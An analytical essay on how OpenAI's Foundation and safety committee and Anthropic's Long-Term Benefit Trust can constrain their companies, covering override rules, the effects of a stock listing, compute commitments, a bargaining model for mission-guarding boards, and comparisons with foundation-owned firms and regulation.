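The evidence behind the three "potentially noncompliant" ratings varies in strength. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that the Group's directors put profit ahead of the mission, because nobody has shown that the decisions that led to it reached them. The concern about the directors' independence is better founded. Sam Altman is the only director employed by OpenAI, but David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run banks (Nubank and BNY, respectively) that OpenAI features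 on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain found that a majority of the directors had business ties that could affect their judgment. The agreements let the Group's board decide which of its members are independent, so a director with such ties may still qualify.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a director besides the SSC's chair who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment later in September met that requirement about a month before the deadline, but two such directors still can't outvote the rest of the board.

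The annual report was due around October 28, 2026, a year after the restructuring closed. If OpenAI had not published one by then, it was in breach. The commitment is stricter than Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only to its stockholders and only every two years. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover when the SSC had delayed models, what staff and money it had, when it learned of safety incidents, and whether the Foundation had its own lawyers. Some of this information would embarrass the company, and the agreements do not seem to require any of it, so OpenAI could comply with a report that mostly describes useful products.

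Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), also meant to be annual, ends with a commentary from the company's trust, the LTBT. OpenAI could copy this by letting the SSC write a chapter without needing management's approval. The attorneys general would learn more from that chapter than from anything the Group wrote about itself.

### How Anthropic's trust can lose its powers

No attorney general backs Anthropic's trust the way one backs OpenAI's Foundation. The trust is protected by the company's charter and the trust agreement, and Anthropic deliberately left a way to override the trust. According to Morley and colleagues, a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Fortune called this a "kill switch" in June 2026.

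The trust is hard to weaken by amending the charter, because an amendment needs the board's approval and the trust chooses most of the board. As the holder of the only Class T share, the trust would also have its own vote on any amendment that harmed the rights of that class. loops found a similar rule in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before the listing, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Nothing in that charter let stockholders overrule the trust, so loops inferred that the trust agreement gave them that power. An amendment to that agreement could change who controls the Class T share without changing the share itself.

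*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up to the 2024 essay on the trust, found that changing the trust's position under an earlier charter required a vote that reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold". The threshold rose in November 2025, a year after the final expansion of the trust's powers. Stockholders then needed 85% of the voting power, or a combination of votes that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock, according to an automated check of that source in Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*. So even before the listing, the founders had a route to changing the trust's position that did not require 85% of the voting power.

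The listing changed who has votes. The founders' Class F share now carries 50.1% of the general vote, and employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value. Rijo reported that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. In the opening summary of its registration statement, Anthropic says Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters" but does not list those matters.

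Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that pays nothing and rarely votes. But the company's summary does not confirm this reading, because it leaves out what employees vote on and what majority they need. Those terms are in the new charter and the trust agreement, both of which Anthropic filed as exhibits. The important details are whether public stockholders must also approve an override, and whether the employees' majority is measured against all Class E shares or only those voted.

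If Mowshowitz is right, the override gives legal power to the kind of alliance between a company's leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. A chief executive in dispute with the trust's directors would not need his employees to threaten to leave, because they could vote. Class E shares pay nothing, but most employees also own ordinary stock, so they would be voting with their savings in mind. Anthropic's staff might still side with the trust on safety, since hundreds of them signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. Staff who moved to a competitor would lose their votes.

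If Anthropic kept the 85% rule for a vote of all stockholders, the founders would have 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9% that Class A stockholders hold, or about 70% of all Class A votes. The public stockholders could never reach 85% without the founders. Under either version, an override needs the founders, so they pose a greater threat to the trust than outside investors do.

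### Was the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had real power. Anthropic had disclosed that stockholders could override the trustees but not how many votes this took, so a few large investors might have had enough. Even if never used, the override could lead the trustees to avoid anything stockholders disliked. The post also suggested that Anthropic might be keeping the agreement private because the details were weak. Anthropic has since answered many of the post's questions.

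| Question in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has the trust elected any directors? | Yes, and its appointees first held a majority of the board in April 2026 |
| How many votes can override it? | Known for the earlier charter; since the listing, the trust agreement and new charter govern |
| Could Amazon and Google reach that number? | Not with their Class N shares, which have no general vote |
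| Who can enforce the trust agreement? | The company and groups of long-standing stockholders, but not the public |
| Will Anthropic publish the agreement? | Yes, it filed the agreement in October 2026 |
| Will it announce changes to the trust? | Mostly, because a listed company must report charter amendments and material changes to stockholders' rights |

The answer about Amazon and Google could change slowly, because non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. But the founders keep 50.1% of the general vote, so the extra Class A shares only divide the remaining 49.9% among more shareholders.

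Anthropic's disclosures have largely resolved the complaint about secrecy. A harder criticism from 2024 remains: Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. The trust has since elected experienced executives whom investors had little reason to dislike, and there is no publicly known case of it forcing a decision on unwilling founders or investors. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees never needed to or avoided a fight they expected to lose.

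The blog accepted that someone might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or acted improperly, and it did not argue that the trust should be as powerful as possible.

### Permanence and mistakes

A board that nobody can override may still be bound by a founders' rule that no longer makes sense. Albert Barnes, an American art collector, required his foundation to keep its paintings in his gallery outside Philadelphia exactly as he had arranged them. In 2002 the foundation was running out of money and asked a court for permission to move to the city. The court gave permission only in December 2004, over objections that it was betraying Barnes's wishes. A delay like that could matter more to an AI company, because its circumstances can change much faster than the foundation's did.

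OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued for flexibility. KSL reported that Anthropic wrote in its filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions protect the mission much less than the trust does, because directors who must weigh a purpose against profit have wide discretion.

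The main objection to Anthropic's override is that the people who can use it have money and jobs at stake in the decisions it would reverse. OpenAI's restructuring agreements are better in this respect, since an attorney general has no shares in the company. But he may have political reasons to agree to a bad change, and he doesn't have the authority over Anthropic's trust that he has over a charity.

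Delay would help with both problems. Sweden's parliament can amend the country's constitutional laws only by voting for the same text twice, with a general election in between. An AI company could require two votes a year apart to weaken its mission-guarding board, but let changes that strengthen the board take effect at once. By the second vote, founders and staff would have seen more of the evidence, and a share sale that was pending at the first vote would have closed.

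A year is too long to wait if the trustees are doing serious damage. The rule would need an exception that let a court quickly suspend a trustee for dishonesty, incapacity or neglect. The exception should not cover decisions that merely cost investors money, because the trust exists partly to make such decisions. Investors would demand a lower share price for accepting the rule, and a company that urgently needed their money might refuse to adopt it.

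### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic says its offering closed on November 20, 2026, after investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The new stockholders can't outvote the founders, but those with enough stock can sue over the company's duty to balance profit and purpose. Delaware lets stockholders of a private PBC bring such a suit only if they hold at least 2% of its shares, which was $19.3 billion of stock at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Once a PBC is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offering price.

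Such a suit would be hard to win, because Delaware courts must accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Stockholders who think the company cares too much about safety have the same right to sue. Buyers can separately sue if the prospectus misled them about the trust, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe the trust accurately but no reason to strengthen it.

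A listing also makes supermajorities harder to reach, because many small investors never vote. If the 85% rule still applies and fewer than 70% of Class A shares are voted, even a unanimous vote would fail. This protects the trust whether it is good or bad. An override that counts only the votes of founders and employees would not face this obstacle, because it would not need outside investors to vote.

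For OpenAI, the main benefit of a listing would be disclosure. Securities rules generally require a company to file important contracts with its large stockholders, so OpenAI Group would probably have to publish the SSC's contract and the Support and Services Agreement. It could black out some terms, as Anthropic did with prices and revenue targets in its agreements with suppliers, but not terms that matter to investors, such as a committee's power to stop the company from selling its main product.

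The offering could also weaken the Foundation. Preparing for it may require new classes of stock or a rewritten charter, and the Foundation would have to approve any change that harmed its rights. Not For Private Gain asks the Foundation to publish any such approval, and asks OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contract and the Foundation's power over directors will survive.

Diluting the Foundation's stake matters less. Other stockholders can already remove Group directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation holds 22.3%, they need about 86% of the remaining shares, and if an offering cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, they would need about 83%. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so investors could not install a director of their own.

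The attorneys general will have the most influence just before the offering. OpenAI will need to tell investors what the restructuring agreements allow, and an unresolved dispute with two states would lower the price or delay the sale. If OpenAI asks to modify the agreements, the attorneys general could insist on publication of the SSC's contract, a budget for its staff and a right for its members to sue. After the listing, tightening the terms would cost public investors who had bought shares under the old ones, including the pension funds of teachers and other voters.

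## Whether these measures can offset commercial dependence

A charter can protect a board's seats and budget, but it can't provide money for chips or keep researchers from leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and several of their suppliers also own stock in them. A mission-guarding board with its own lawyers, staff and copy of the model weights could still back down if its decision angered people the company couldn't survive without.

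### What the companies owe, and to whom

In early November 2026, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that came with conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). An amended filing a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that half of this, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030.

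Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, and the company has the money to pay it. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock offering and the private sale alongside it, and Mowshowitz found in its October filing that it already had $131 billion on hand. Assuming even payments after the first year, these sums would cover the commitments for about two and a half years if Anthropic earned nothing, though it would also have salaries to pay. For now, investors can't put much pressure on Anthropic by refusing to invest more.

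A loss of revenue would hurt more because Anthropic owes many of its bills whether or not it uses the capacity. If the board stopped the company from selling its best model, it would still owe those bills but have less income to pay them. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a board decision that lowered revenue could also reduce the funding Anthropic may draw, without anyone at Google choosing to pressure the board.

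Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November.

OpenAI depends much more on new money. A July 2026 presentation projected that from 2026 to 2030 the company would spend $278 billion more than it took in, or about $4.6 billion a month, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, $80 billion of it from two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia. In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises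 $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That amount would cover the projected shortfall for less than three months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Part marked non-cancelable | $441.7 billion | No terms disclosed |
| Spending expected by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion of existing commitments | About $856 billion on computing and infrastructure |
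| Most recent money raised | About $117 billion, November 2026 | $11 billion, November 2026 |
| Suppliers that own stock | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |

The contract figures in the table's first two rows come from AIStockWire's tracker, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). They are rough because the tracker counts contracts at their maximum value. "Non-cancelable" is too strong, because Anthropic can end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

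The OpenAI Foundation could not replace the company's investors even by selling its whole stake. That stake, if it is still about 22% of OpenAI Group, was worth roughly $275 billion at the November valuation, slightly less than the projected shortfall.

### A simple bargaining calculation

Let *G* be what the mission gains if a board's decision stands, *p* the chance that holding firm leads to a walkout or a funding cut, and *L* what the mission would lose if that happened. The board should hold firm if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*.

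Suppose a board wants to dismiss its chief executive and values the change at 20 points. Losing most of the staff or the investors would set the mission back 100 points, and the board puts the chance of this at 50%. The expected loss of 50 points exceeds the gain of 20, so the board gives in. It would dismiss the chief executive only if the chance were below 20%.

The next table changes the inputs for one measure at a time. All the numbers are invented.

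| Measure | Chance of a walkout or funding cut | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Retention payments and guaranteed share sales | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| A partner's promise to keep supplying computing power and not to recruit whole teams | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| A committed emergency successor | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Model weights and chips under the board's control | 50% | 80 | 40 |
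| An endowment invested outside the company | 50% | 90 | 45 |
| All five | 19% | 72 | 14 |

No single measure outweighs a gain of 20, but the five together do if each lowers its input by the same proportion as it would alone. The partner's promise has the largest effect and is also the hardest to get.

Board staff, access to records and outside evaluators mainly help the board find out whether a fight is worth having. Suppose the 20 points are an average, with a one-in-three chance that the chief executive is dangerous and removing him is worth 60 points, and a two-in-three chance that the complaints against him are unfounded and removing him is worth nothing. A board that can't tell which is true gives in every time, because the average gain of 20 points is less than the expected loss of 50 from a walkout. A board with good staff learns the truth and holds firm when the gain is 60. With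 the chance of a walkout still at 50%, it comes out 10 points ahead in a third of cases, or about 3 points on average. If the board can publish what its staff found, that chance may also fall.

Lawyers, secure seats and rules that are hard to undo mostly protect the other measures.

The rule overstates the case for holding firm, because it counts the full gain even if the staff leave. Employees who go to a competitor may do there what the board had forbidden, as OpenAI's would probably have done at Microsoft. If a walkout also wipes out the gain, the board should hold firm only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. With all five measures in place, the first figure is 16 points and the second is 14, so the board should still hold firm, but by a narrow margin.

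The chance of a walkout also depends on what employees and investors expect the board to do. If they think it will give in, they risk little by threatening to leave, and each person who signs a protest letter makes it easier for others to sign. If they think it will hold firm, they have to consider that they may end up carrying out a threat that costs them money too. Measures that make the board look able to hold out therefore also make a walkout less likely, an effect the table leaves out.

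The board's position weakens as the company becomes more valuable to the mission. If that value doubles, perhaps because a foundation's medical grants now depend on the company's shares, the expected loss with all five measures rises to about 28 points and the board gives in again. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in late 2023 to $1.25 trillion three years later, so measures that would have been adequate then could be far too weak now.

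### What the SSC's two delays cost

Delaying a release usually puts much less at risk than dismissing a chief executive. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC's two formal requests for delay met no pushback. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not disclosed which models the requests concerned, how long the delays lasted or why the committee wanted them. Any estimate of what the delays cost is therefore a guess.

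Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue, about $36 billion in 2026, by 10%. Holding it back for two weeks would cost about $140 million, or 0.01% of the company's value in November. An employee with $8 million in shares would lose about $900. Few people would resign over that, and no investor would fight the Foundation over it. The cost would be higher if a competitor released a similar model in those two weeks and customers switched.

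So the two delays are good evidence that the SSC's formal power works when using it costs the company little, but little evidence that it works when the decision is expensive. Management may have agreed that the models weren't ready, or the committee may ask only for delays it expects management to accept. It would help to know the longest delay the committee has imposed on executives who wanted to go ahead.

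A more expensive pause came that summer, when OpenAI stopped some of its training and evaluation work as its Astra model approached the company's critical level for cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain attributes this pause to the company rather than the committee. The pause also followed the attack on Hugging Face, when carrying on as usual would have been embarrassing.

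### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

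*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

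Both men could be right, since Amodei was describing the risk to Anthropic's competitive position and Lifland was describing the benefit to everyone else. A delay can do a company a lot of harm even if it benefits the public very little.

The decision is evidence that Anthropic's management will accept some commercial cost for safety. It doesn't test the board's power, because nobody had to overrule the chief executive. If the LTBT's directors had wanted a six-week delay and Amodei had wanted none, they would have faced opposition from the people who supported him in this decision. The directors would at least have an easier argument next time, since management has now said publicly that the company can bear a delay of this length.

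A longer halt to the company's central plans would be a much harder test. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Directors who halted this work, which Amodei wants the law to slow down, would be taking away what investors had just paid for.

### Companies owned by foundations

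In northern Europe, charitable foundations have for generations controlled large companies such as the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations rarely gave up ownership, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and had higher survival rates.

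Some of that difference probably arises because founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already profitable and stable, which would have lasted longer under most owners. Survival is also a poor measure of whether a foundation can make a company turn down profit for a mission. And the finding about managers isn't obviously good news for a board that may need to dismiss one.

A better test of a foundation's power came in 2025, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company had lost more than half its market value since mid-2024, as its competitor Eli Lilly took the lead in weight-loss drugs, and it had already changed its chief executive. The Foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept. In October, the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave. The Foundation holds about 28% of the shares but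 77% of the votes, so its candidates were certain to win at the shareholders' meeting in November. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, took over as chair.

The Foundation had formal control, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, but its opponents had very little to threaten it with. Novo Nordisk made a profit of about 100 billion Danish kroner in 2024 and did not need new investors. Nobody had offered to hire the company's entire staff, and anyone who left would have left the patents and factories behind. The Foundation's holding company had a large portfolio of other investments to fall back on, and a new chair who knew the business was ready to take over. The Foundation was also trying to make the company more successful, which gave other stockholders less reason to resist than if it had been giving up sales on principle.

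| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's equity | About 28% | About 22% | Almost none |
| Power over the board | 77% of stockholders' votes | Appoints all directors | Elects four of seven directors |
| Does the company need new money? | No | Yes, about $278 billion by 2030 | Not soon, but it has about $900 billion of commitments |
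| Known conflict with the company | Replaced most of the board in 2025 | None since the 2025 restructuring | None |

OpenAI's Foundation has more legal power over its company's board than the Danish foundation has, but much less practical leverage. Foundation-owned companies often fund their growth from profits, partly because selling new shares can dilute the foundation's control. OpenAI's Class N shares prevent that dilution, but each sale of new shares still needs willing buyers, who can ask what the board has done lately and what it might do next.

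This dependence may shrink. OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company that pays for its own growth is more like Novo Nordisk. But in an interview that Not For Private Gain cites, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, the Foundation's hardest decisions will come while the company still needs billions of dollars a month from investors.

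The OpenAI Foundation could already hold outside investments and have a successor ready, as the Danish foundation did, but it has no equivalent of the patents and factories that stay behind when people leave.

### The case that rights and resources are enough for most decisions

Most decisions a mission-guarding board faces are closer to a two-week delay than to the dismissal of a founder. The board asks for another test, a repair or a later release date. The company loses little, many employees agree, and nobody has a reason to resign. On this view, a board that is well informed and can pay for its own advice will get its way nearly every time, as the SSC apparently has.

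Safety decisions can also help a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once those recruits told them why they had joined. If that is common, a board that takes a visible stand for safety may attract some staff while annoying others. Amodei also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the training delay partly supports the claim.

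People who take this view can explain the OpenAI board's defeat in 2023 as an unusual combination of misfortunes. A prepared board could have avoided at least two of them, the lack of published reasons and the unwilling successor.

However, counting decisions is misleading if a few matter far more than the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic set up unusual governing bodies for cases in which safety and profit seriously conflict, not for disputes over two-week delays. No public record shows a board winning such a conflict at either company. Even Anthropic's outside counsel, Morley and colleagues, called its trust "a kind of modest experiment".

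### The case that capital and talent win when the stakes are high

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors will seldom put other interests ahead of stockholders', even where the law lets them, because stockholders elect them and their pay depends on the share price. They and Kobi Kastiel tested this in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) by examining more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states that let directors consider employees and communities when they negotiate. The directors got good terms for stockholders, and often for themselves, but hardly anything for anyone else.

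A mission-guarding board is meant to remove those incentives. Tallarita returned to the problem in a November 2026 podcast about Anthropic's filing. According to Frazier's summary in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (2026), the conversation covered what would make a safety commitment last when it is in stark tension with profit.

Directors with no financial stake in the company still depend on people who have one. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. If so, the nonprofit had to promise investors a return and give employees shares, which gave both groups a reason to resist the nonprofit later. The directors' own priorities may also change. Because so many of them sit on both of OpenAI's boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential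 for profits," the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, counts the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's among only three companies that have ever given mission guardians power to override investors. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board with authority over its social mission. In 2021 that board backed a decision to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. The board sued, and years of further disputes followed, including a complaint that Unilever had dismissed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. Because Unilever owned the assets, it could sell them without winning the argument about the mission. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected on this point, since the Group needs its consent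 to sell material assets.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried 2026) looks at the same history from the investors' side. Fried and his co-author see guardians like these as a danger to a company's investors, and think this can explain why Anthropic let a supermajority of investors remove its trustees. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.) If investors generally share this view, then before investing they will demand a way to override the guardians, so commercial interests may prevail long before any crisis.

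Still, three companies are very few to base a general rule on. Novo Nordisk is one of Europe's largest companies, and its directors lost a dispute over its future to a foundation with a minority of the shares. Investors and staff also don't always want the same thing. They were on the same side at OpenAI in 2023, but hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed a petition for a way to slow AI development. If a board halted a dangerous model and the researchers who had tested it agreed, investors would have trouble replacing those researchers. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that a board will probably lose if investors and staff both oppose it and the staff have somewhere else to go.

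### The case that only public regulation can supply the missing force

A board can bind only its own company. If it halts a model, employees can build a similar one elsewhere and investors can pay for it. This makes it attractive for them to resist the board, and the halt may achieve nothing even if the board holds firm. A law that applied to every developer would remove both problems.

Suppose that such a law cut the chance of a walkout in the invented example from 50% to 15%, because no competitor could offer the staff the forbidden work. The expected loss would fall to 15 points, and the board would hold firm without any of the five measures. It would do so even on the stricter test, which counts the gain as lost if the staff leave, because the expected gain would be 17 points. No contract that a board could sign by itself would have as large an effect.

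Amodei himself asks for such a law. He wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He argues that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block releases and training runs. He expects contested judgments and "many huge problems", but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

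National law has a similar weakness to a board's decision, on a larger scale. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

Regulators would also need somebody inside the company, because they are likely to learn of a problem later than a well-informed board would. They also usually have to show that a legal threshold has been crossed, whereas a board can order a two-week delay because its staff are uneasy about a test result. The claim that only regulation can help therefore goes too far. Legislators could also strengthen boards instead of replacing them. For example, a law could bar every AI developer from making job offers to whole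 teams at another company for 90 days after that company's board had halted a model or dismissed its chief executive over safety, though individuals could still change jobs. A law would avoid the antitrust problems of a private agreement, and because it would bind every developer, none would have to worry that a competitor would hire the team first.
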